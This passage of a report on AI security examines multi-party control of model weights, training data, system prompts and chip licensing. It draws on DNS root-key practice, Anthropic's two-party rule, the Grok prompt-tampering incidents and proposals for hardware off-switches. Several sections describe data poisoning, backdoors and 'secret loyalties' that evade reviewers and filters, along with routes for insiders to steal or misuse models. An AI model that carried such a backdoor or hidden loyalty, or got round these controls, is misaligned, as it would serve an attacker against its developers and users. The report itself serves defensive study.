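A compromise would use a post-quantum KSK and keep a ZSK with short signatures. Only the list of keys would become much larger, and few queries are for that list. The trust anchor, which takes years to replace, would have the stronger protection, while PTI and Verisign could change the ZSK's algorithm more quickly if someone broke it. Current DNSSEC rules do not allow this, because a zone that lists a key for an algorithm must sign all its records with that algorithm.

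## Multi-party control of model weights

PTI can revoke a stolen root key, but an AI developer cannot revoke stolen model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights work on any suitable computers, whether or not anyone else trusts them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that a thief could run stolen weights out of reach of the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

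### How weights differ from a root key

The table compares the DNS root key with a model that has a trillion weights, also called parameters, each stored in two bytes.

| | DNS root key | Weights of a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Under 2 kilobytes | 2 terabytes |
| Copies | A few HSMs and backups at two sites | At least one in every data centre that runs the model |
| Use | About four times a year | Continuous |
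| Where it is readable | Inside one HSM during a ceremony | Inside every group of processors running the model |
| After a theft | The owner can revoke and replace it | The stolen copy keeps working |

Some methods of sharing a key do not suit model weights, which are much larger than keys and used often. Shamir's scheme could split the weights, but each share would be as big as the original, so five shares of 2 terabytes of weights would take up 10 terabytes. Someone would also have to reassemble the weights before the model could run.

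Running a large model on shares of its weights is possible in principle but far too slow for ordinary use. Threshold signing takes each holder only a few multiplications and additions, while a large model needs hundreds of billions or more for each word it generates. Some of the model's other steps would also require the holders to exchange messages throughout the calculation.

Developers can instead encrypt the weights and divide control of the encryption key. They can also exploit the weights' size, the only property in the table that favours the owner.

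### Limiting how fast data can leave

Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief can copy 2 terabytes out of a data centre in 27 minutes. If the owner limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft takes about 23 days, which gives security staff more time to notice it.

The limit does not protect the encryption key, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long and would take a fraction of a millisecond to transmit. The owner therefore has to limit the movement of encrypted weights too, since a thief who had already copied them would need only the key.

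A thief can also shrink the weights by storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen. This usually makes a model slightly worse, but it cuts the copying time from 23 days to less than six. If the building has ten connections, each limited to 1 megabyte per second, a thief who used them all could copy the smaller weights in about 14 hours.

The limit must also leave room for the model's legitimate output. If a popular service sends its users 40 megabytes of text per second, a limit high enough to allow that would also allow the full-size weights to be sent out in 14 hours. A low limit is easier to maintain on a model that only a company's own researchers use.

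In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing network traffic. Its systems look for unusual traffic and can block it. The company expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights before being detected would be very hard. It described the limits as more specific to protecting weights than two-party authorization, which it called an established practice at other security-conscious organisations.

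In the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further and call for hardware that enforces a fixed limit on outgoing data, even if nobody notices a theft. They set no figure because the limit depends on the size of the model and how long the owner wants a theft to take. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output the owner needs to send. To reduce that output, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or processing results before sending them.

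### Releasing the key to approved hardware

An HSM cannot run a large model, but it can guard the key that decrypts one. A scheme of this kind could work as follows:

1. **Encryption.** When training ends, software encrypts the weights with a random 32-byte key. An HSM keeps the key, and ordinary storage holds the encrypted weights.
2. **Approval.** A quorum of custodians, say three of five, approves a policy that states which program may receive the key, on which machines and until when.
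3. **Attestation.** An accelerator, the specialised processor that runs the model, hashes its own firmware and the program it has loaded. It also creates a temporary key pair. It signs the hashes, the temporary public key and a random number supplied by the key server, using a private key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
4. **Release.** The key server checks this signature against the manufacturer's root certificate and compares the hashes with the approved ones. If they match, the HSM encrypts the weights' key under the temporary public key. The host computer passes the result to the accelerator but cannot read it.
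5. **Loading.** The accelerator blocks the host from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model.
6. **Shutdown.** The accelerator erases the key and the weights.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old attestation. The temporary key ensures that only the accelerator that passed the check can open the package.

| Place | State of the weights |
|---|---|
| Storage and backups | Encrypted |
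| Network and host computer's memory | Encrypted |
| Links between accelerators | Encrypted if the hardware supports it |
| Accelerator memory and computing cores | In the clear |
| Accelerators during training | In the clear, and constantly changing |

The weights have to be unencrypted while the accelerator computes with them, so Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around the memory and cores as well as around the part of the chip that stores keys. Current products do not offer this much protection. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the host's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial security claims for such chips exclude physical attacks. Researchers published physical attacks on this kind of hardware in 2025. Buyers cannot add the missing protection later because manufacturers have to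 design it into the chip years before they sell it.

The scheme also makes the weights' security depend on the manufacturer's root keys, which the AI company's custodians don't control. The key server trusts the manufacturer's certificate, so someone with the matching private key could certify a fake accelerator and receive the key that decrypts the weights. The manufacturer also signs the firmware, and a thief with that signing key could install firmware that switched off the memory protection and reported false hashes.

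Custodians also cannot approve every release of the key. If 1,000 machines each restart once a month, the server has to release the key about 33 times a day. The custodians would instead approve the release policy, and software would apply it to each request, much as a certificate authority's software signs certificates with an issuing key. Anyone who could add a program to the policy's approved list without the custodians' approval could obtain the weights through a normal release.

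Even an approved program may be unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a compromised host could combine several permitted operations, each harmless by itself, to send data out. The Visa Security Module had a similar weakness. Their draft suggests having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved order of operations, or allowing only larger blocks of code that someone has checked as a whole. They are unsure whether either method is practical for training and research.

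### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels for AI developers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attackers that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
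| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations in their highest-priority operations |

The 2026 draft covers the top level. It assumes an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts, working for years with up to $1 billion and knowledge well ahead of published research. The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit that wrote the draft, wants AI companies to be able to adopt this level within six months of deciding to do so, by 2028 or 2029. The draft's listed contributors include the chief information security officer (CISO) of OpenAI, a deputy CISO of Anthropic and a former CISO of Google DeepMind, though being listed does not mean they endorse the whole document.

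Version 0.1 of the draft, published in March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. Three of them resemble the controls on root keys.

Dual authorization requires two authorized people to approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them. At least one must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearance levels. A company can enforce this with approval software or by splitting a key so that neither person knows the whole key. Approval software is weaker because its administrator may be able to bypass it.

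At least two people with the highest clearance must be in the secure area at all times. Everyone else, including staff with the next-highest clearance and suppliers' engineers, needs a continuous escort. Visitors enter through a pair of interlocking doors. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones.

**Weight enclaves.** A weight enclave is an isolated network that contains only systems that need the weights directly, such as those for training and running the model. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers cannot enter and run new code there. Experiments written by AI systems run outside the enclave, in confined environments. Enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, so the company must move large files between them on encrypted disks.

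The rule on disks is a problem for companies that train one model across several data centres, because those sites normally exchange large amounts of data constantly. The draft suggests that some training might manage with one delivery of disks a day, but calls this speculative. The disks are also an exception to the outbound limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the protection depends on the encryption and on the people who handle the disks.

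Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can screen their custodians well enough, because employers lack the records and legal powers that governments use for security clearances. The draft also lets a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its secure facilities, and leaves open whether such a certificate means much. An outside inspector would be more useful when the company's leaders are the threat. The draft gives no role to outside key holders, unlike the arrangements for the DNS root.

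### Anthropic's two-party rule

Anthropic has published the most useful company account of these controls for comparison with root keys. In October 2024, it planned to end permanent, high-level access to weights and to plant fake weights as a trap for intruders. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which included two-party authorization.

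An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must then approve the request. Permission expires automatically after a limited time. An attacker who takes over one employee's account should therefore still need to deceive or compromise someone else to reach the weights.

The protection depends on how many people can approve a request. If any two of 50 employees can act together, the rule is effectively 2-of-50. If each has an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 9%, compared with 0.2% for the 2-of-7 rule calculated earlier. The SL5 draft might require one of the two to come from a group of five custodians, which would reduce the chance to just under 2%. The corrupt employees would still have to find each other, but a larger pool gives a dishonest requester more people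 to approach.

Anthropic does not claim that its rule will stop every insider. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets safeguards for more capable models, originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the scope of ASL-3 security. On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, the company widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders (Anthropic, 2026).

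Anthropic calls an insider "sophisticated" if they have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access, so even a researcher with no hacking skills could qualify. ASL-3 does not promise protection against sophisticated insiders, who include the employees who make requests under the two-party rule. The second approval still makes theft harder for these employees.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten controls on model weights, including approval by a second employee, limits on outbound data and hourly re-login for privileged cloud accounts. It left sophisticated insiders and state attackers capable of entirely new methods out of scope, writing that stopping them would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

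The position was much the same six months later. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that no leading AI developer, including itself, could yet stop these attackers. It listed the same ten controls but removed caveats about six of them from the public version, without saying which six. The omission may help hide weaknesses from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the two-party rule has exceptions.

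Anthropic also expected its model weights to become harder to protect. It was adding computing capacity from providers whose security varied, and AI was making attackers more capable. Stealing the weights would become more attractive as Anthropic closed other ways to extract a model's abilities.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modeled a typical developer in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using the safety frameworks published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with other public documents. They assumed that the developer used some mixture of multi-party access, outbound limits and hardware login keys, but cautioned that not every company necessarily has all of these. The documents described how developers enforce access rules, but not who writes them. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the rule-writer may well be someone inside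 the company. The missing information is important for a two-party rule because whoever writes the rule can also change the list of approvers.

### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Most AI companies run at least some of their models on computers that belong to someone else. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its policy (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy). The argument had four steps:

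- The policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams.
- Amazon and Google ran Claude in many of their data centres, and Microsoft was about to do so.
- A senior executive at one of these companies could give an espionage team physical access to the machines, for instance by having staff alter the access logs.
- A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine.

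Habryka estimated only a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk in the following year. His main complaint was that the policy promised more than Anthropic could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy CISO, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including approval for access to model deployments and protection against insiders.

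A second reply on Anthropic's behalf argued instead that the threat was out of scope because the 14 May change had excluded sophisticated insiders. Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's employees, not executives at Amazon or Google. Habryka suggested naming cloud providers as an exception or at least defining the word. The February 2026 report kept nearly the same definition, which leaves unclear whether insiders include a cloud provider's staff.

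Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon designed its servers so that none of its operators could read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. Habryka answered that people with unlimited access to hardware had a long record of defeating such protections.

Habryka's reading of "insiders" is more natural, because the policy's list of attackers refers to "internal employees". But without details of the partners' security, outsiders cannot tell whether a team could have extracted the weights, so they cannot establish a breach. The second reply also concedes the practical point, because if a cloud provider's executives are out of scope, the policy does not promise to stop them.

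A two-party rule inside Anthropic cannot prevent a cloud provider's staff from accessing the weights, because they can reach machines in their own building without using Anthropic's approval system. Releasing the decryption key only to attested hardware would help, since the provider would then handle only encrypted weights, but it would not be enough against a team able to physically attack the accelerators.

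### Misusing a model without taking a copy

Someone who can send requests to a running model may not need its weights to misuse it. The intruder at DigiNotar used keys that stayed inside the company's HSMs, and an insider can similarly use a model that stays inside its enclave. Attestation shows that approved software is running on approved hardware, but not that the person using the model has a legitimate purpose.

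In 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key for sending requests to Anthropic's models. They used the models for work outside their assignments. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

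Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip in April and cut off the access within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The contractors did not try to copy the model, so two-party authorization and outbound limits played no part.

From May 2025 until April 2026, the filters were off for all of the roughly 50,000 contractors who gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no worrying misuse.

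Insiders can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts such an attack as successful if it collects about 10,000 or more transcripts and they measurably improve the other model at high-risk tasks. If each transcript had 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of about four bytes each, 10,000 transcripts would total 400 megabytes and take less than seven minutes to send out at 1 megabyte per second. An outbound limit designed to protect the weights would therefore barely slow the thief, though the thief would not get a full copy of the model.

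Monitoring can catch some of this misuse. In 2026 Anthropic checked all the output from some common internal tools, but only 0.2% of the requests and answers in one category of other internal traffic. If an insider made 100 harmful requests in that category and the system sampled independently, the chance that it checked at least one would be 18%.

Companies could also apply dual control to accounts that bypass the filters. A second person could approve each account, set an expiry date and limit how much it may use the model. The company could log every request from these accounts on a system that their users cannot change. Approving each request would be impractical, but few people should need an unfiltered model, so reviewing the accounts would take little time.

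## Multi-party approval of training runs and model changes

Someone who can alter a model during training does not need to steal its weights, because if nobody notices the change, the developer will run the altered model in its own data centres and offer it to customers. To prevent this, several people would have to approve what goes into the model, as well as who can copy it. But a large training run lasts weeks or months, so a quorum could not approve all of it at once.

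### What there is to approve

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model into sabotage, which makes it less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion can mean a political slant or a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a certain trigger. In the worst case, which Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty, the model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. They considered backdoors already feasible and thought models might soon be capable enough for secret loyalties.

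An attacker could attempt this at several points, and a second person could check something different at each.

| Stage | What the second person can check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Each edited line and the test results | Harm that arises from several edits together |
| Data | Sources, samples and the results of filters | A few hundred poisoned documents among billions |
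| Configuration | Differences from the approved settings | An effect that appears only in the finished model |
| Checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) | Whether its hash matches the copy last saved | Harm already present in that copy |
| Release | Test results and the hash of the tested model | Behaviour that the tests did not trigger |
| Instructions given to the released model | The full wording | Other software that adds to the wording |

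Banerjee and Aarne recommend multi-party authorization for changes to datasets, updates to data-filtering algorithms, and releases. Before a release, someone independent should verify that the weights match an authorized checkpoint. A log should record who approved the release, which tests they relied on, and how the model should behave.

Comparing hashes works well against a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so the developer can detect a swap by regularly hashing the weights on its servers. The comparison does not protect against poisoning that was already in the approved model.

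### Why data is hard to approve

Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. They imagine a much larger model, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would need to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to get past the filter. At an average of 1,150 tokens each, they would make up only 0.0003% of the data.

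A human reviewer would be very unlikely to find the remaining 250 poisoned documents. If the other documents were of similar length, there would be about 87 billion of them. Someone who read 1,000 at random would have a one in 350,000 chance of seeing a poisoned one.

Two honest reviewers could read every document in a training set and approve it without recognising that it was poisoned. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, researchers told an AI judge exactly how the poisoning worked and what behaviour it produced, and the judge still failed to filter out the poisoned samples. In another attack, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data.

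Approving data mostly means controlling who supplies and changes it. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record the source and date of each document, or the model that generated it, and to log every later change. Under the SL5 draft, all outside data would stay in a separate staging area until it passed automatic screening, and people would review anything flagged. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

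A two-person rule is more promising for post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model answers. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker usually needs inside access to change it. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check this data less carefully than text from the internet because they underestimate the threat from their own insiders.

### Signed code

The SL5 draft requires weight enclaves to run only tested and signed code, including every small program that an accelerator executes. It allows AI systems to run experiments outside the enclaves without full human review, because AI models may soon write and run most of a developer's experiments.

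A signature shows that someone with the signing key approved the program, so the signature's value depends on how well the program was reviewed. Carlucci and colleagues question whether human reviewers have time to review all the code changes in a company that uses AI agents. They also point out that reviewers judge each change individually. Ten small edits might each remove a check that looked redundant, and the tenth reviewer would approve a program with no checks left. Someone would also need to compare the whole program periodically with an earlier approved version.

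### Replaying a training run

A developer could instead let someone check the run afterwards. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that developers keep a training transcript that others can verify. A verifier would rerun training from one checkpoint with the recorded code and data, then compare the result with the next checkpoint.

A complete record of a training run would be enormous. Banerjee and Aarne list what it might hold for every step, including the weights before and after, the data used and the random numbers. For a model with 2 terabytes of weights and a run of 100,000 steps, the weights alone would take up 200,000 terabytes. Saving every thousandth copy would reduce this to 200 terabytes and divide the run into 100 stretches. If someone had tampered with one stretch and the verifier replayed ten at random, the chance of catching it would be 10%.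 Replaying all 100 would take about as much computation as the original training.

The larger obstacle is that the same code and data usually don't produce exactly the same weights twice. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a processor keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the other 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Thousands of processors working in parallel finish their parts in a slightly different order each time, and the small differences grow over many steps.

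Two honest runs therefore end with different hashes, and an auditor who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out tampering. The auditor could accept nearly identical weights, but an attacker might then hide a small change within the permitted difference. Developers could also fix the order of every calculation, but this would usually slow training. Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on repeatable training.

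The verifier would need the developer's code and data, which are trade secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest repeating parts of the training run in a data centre that all sides trust to keep the code and data secret, but they admit that building one would be "a tall order".

Even an exact replay of a training run would show only that the recorded code and data produced the weights. It would expose a secret extra round of training but not a poisoned dataset, because replaying the run with the same poisoned data would produce the same weights.

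### The change to Grok's instructions

Changing how a released model behaves can be much easier than tampering with its training. Developers place standing instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation. Anyone who can edit this text can alter the model's answers to every user within minutes, without changing the weights.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone edited the instructions of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to answer unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its review process. The company did not name the person who made the change or explain how they bypassed the review.

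xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). After the one in May it announced three remedies:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

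The next failure came less than two months later, on 7 July, when an update to other software brought back a set of old instructions, as xAI explained in a thread quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and the update was live for 16 hours.

xAI quoted some of the instructions it blamed, including one about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this text did not appear anywhere in the published history of Grok's prompts. Staff updated that history by hand, and Willison recommended making publication automatic.

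The prompts on GitHub resembled a public log, but nothing forced Grok's servers to use them. A browser that enforces Certificate Transparency rejects a certificate that lacks promises from logs to record it. Grok's servers had no such check and ran instructions that nobody had published. xAI could have had the servers hash the complete instructions just before use and refuse any version that two reviewers had not signed. That could have stopped both changes, because the check would cover the final text wherever each part came from. Switching the check off would also need a second person's approval.

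xAI did keep publishing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported in November 2025 that xAI regularly released the full prompts for its Grok products, while Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their most advanced systems.

### Chips that stop without a licence

A company's own servers cannot enforce a rule against the company, so several researchers have proposed building the approval requirement into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that act as temporary passwords. Each unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another licence.

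Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) works as follows:

1. A small security circuit inside the chip generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to an authoriser, who signs a licence for it.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the circuit disables the logic around it.

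The chip stops by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip with no internet connection. Thousands of these circuits would be spread through each chip, and disabling any part would spoil the whole calculation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used accelerator.

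The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. On 10,000 chips, a run of that size needs 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip. If each licence allowed one chip to perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations, the authoriser would have to issue 100,000 licences. A quorum could approve the run, but software would have to sign the licences, just as it signs certificates at a certificate authority.

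### Who would hold the licence key

The licence key would be a new kind of root key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have a central authority, such as a national regulator or a treaty body, issue licences, and warns that people might forge them. Whoever controlled the key could use it to stop a rival's chips as well as a dangerous training run.

Other proposals divide this power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes chips that would start a job only when all parties have signed it, but calls the idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) includes a similar rule among the hardware features that states could require under a chip treaty. In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggests that industrial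 AI chips should need weekly signatures from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies could not switch off only one country's chips.

Requiring everyone to sign makes an outage likely. Suppose five states hold the keys, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or failing to sign in a given month. Under a five-of-five rule, the chips would stop in 23% of months. Under a four-of-five rule, they would stop in about 2%, but four states could then approve a run over the fifth's objection. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) raises the same problem for any shared control of an AI system, because holders might shut down their part so often that the system would not be worth sharing.

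A threshold signature would suit this arrangement, though none of these proposals works out the details. The chip would need only one public key, and the states could replace a member by issuing new shares without changing the chip.

Replacing the key itself would be much harder. According to Ansari, Petrie's design stores the public keys in memory that the factory writes permanently, and checks licences with ECDSA. If someone stole the private key, millions of chips would continue to accept forged licences. If the holders lost it, the chips would stop permanently. If someone broke the version of ECDSA that the chips used, no software update could give the chips a new algorithm. A designer could reduce these risks by including spare public keys and more than one algorithm, but this would require extra circuits.

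### What exists in 2026

Politicians and researchers have proposed many such controls, but almost no hardware for them exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include switches to disable chips, four require an authority's approval before training, and three include offline licences.

Ansari found that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty were also the least mature. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and software can access them. By an estimate Ansari cites, chipmakers would take 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, which would take another four years to become widespread.

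The scheme would not cover chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Satellites might miss a site with fewer than about 10,000 chips as powerful as the H100. Developers could also spread a training run across several small sites, or find methods that need less computation.

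Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering the known chips in monitored buildings, where inspectors could watch them and cut the power if necessary. This needs no new chips, but countries would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive facilities.

A licence also limits the amount of computation without showing its purpose. Unless the signers could inspect the job, they would have to trust the developer's description of it and could be deceived, as Bybit's signers were. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove certain facts about a run without revealing its secrets. A proof that the run stays below a size limit seems feasible, but nobody knows how to write a proof that the finished model will be safe.

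### Public logs for AI software

Companies can publish evidence about their AI software without waiting for new chips. Apple announced the best-known example, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. Its servers handle requests that are too demanding for the AI models on an iPhone. Apple puts a hash of each software release in a public append-only log and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The phone sends a request only if the server's attestation shows that its software matches an entry in the log.

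Apple therefore cannot secretly install a version that spies on one user without breaking its own system. But Apple also makes the phone, the server and its chip, and runs the log, so users have to trust it not to change several of these at once.

Model signing applies a similar idea to the weights. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can check that the files are complete and unchanged. If the signer uses a short-lived certificate linked to an existing account, a public log records the signature. Developers can search the log to find out whether someone else has signed a model in their name.

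Outsiders cannot calculate the hash of a model whose weights are secret, but publishing the hash still commits the developer to one version. An inspector with access to the weights could later check that they match. Shavit similarly suggests that companies publish hashes of their training transcripts. Scher and Thiergart propose running a model in protected hardware during testing and use, to prove that people receive the version that was tested, although they doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a state.

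None of these records describes how a model behaves. A log can show when a company replaced its model, but not whether the new one is more honest. A model with a secret loyalty would still have a valid signature and a normal log entry.

### Who appoints the approvers?

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as insiders who face unusually weak restraints. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If a chief executive wanted a model biased in their favour, approvers employed by the company would have to refuse their boss.

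Approvers who refuse a release could lose their jobs. In June 2026 a former xAI engineer alleged that the company had fired him for raising concerns about Grok's safety (Mullick, 2026, *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*). Whether or not the allegation is true, an approver who believes it may hesitate to refuse a release.

It can also be unclear who has authority to refuse. Carlucci and colleagues found a named role in the documents they studied that could widen a model's use before an audit was complete, but none that could narrow it. Companies may have given someone that power without saying so.

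Some proposals would share control with outsiders. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes ways to require several parties to agree before a model can be trained or run. One is to split the model so that each party holds different weights and nobody can run it alone. *ARCHES* describes a hypothetical institute that worries about the risks another might take with a new AI technology, and so gives the other some direct control over the first institute's use of the technology. These schemes suit organisations that want to restrain each other, but they would slow a commercial service that answers millions of people.

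None of them gives outsiders a role in a single company's releases like the one Crypto Officers have in the DNS root. The root's rules suggest how such a role might work, although this is an inference and has not been tested in AI. Five people without ties to the company could each hold a share of a release key, with three needed to sign. Different bodies, such as a university, a regulator and a customers' group, would appoint them for fixed terms, so that the company could not replace them after they refused to sign. They would receive the test results, a list of changes since the last version and the hash of the weights. The servers would load only weights with a valid signature.

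Stopping a model should take fewer people than releasing one. Any two of the five might be able to order a return to the last approved version, which would let the company fix an urgent fault without waiting for a full quorum. The company could still edit the system prompt unless the signature covered that too.

The company would also still own the servers, so its leaders could order staff to remove the signature check, just as PTI's staff could drill open the deposit boxes. Attestation and a public log would make such a change visible if customers' software refused to connect to unlisted versions, as Apple's phones do. These measures would not reveal a model that the company used only internally, and an executive could use a secretly loyal model there without asking for a release.
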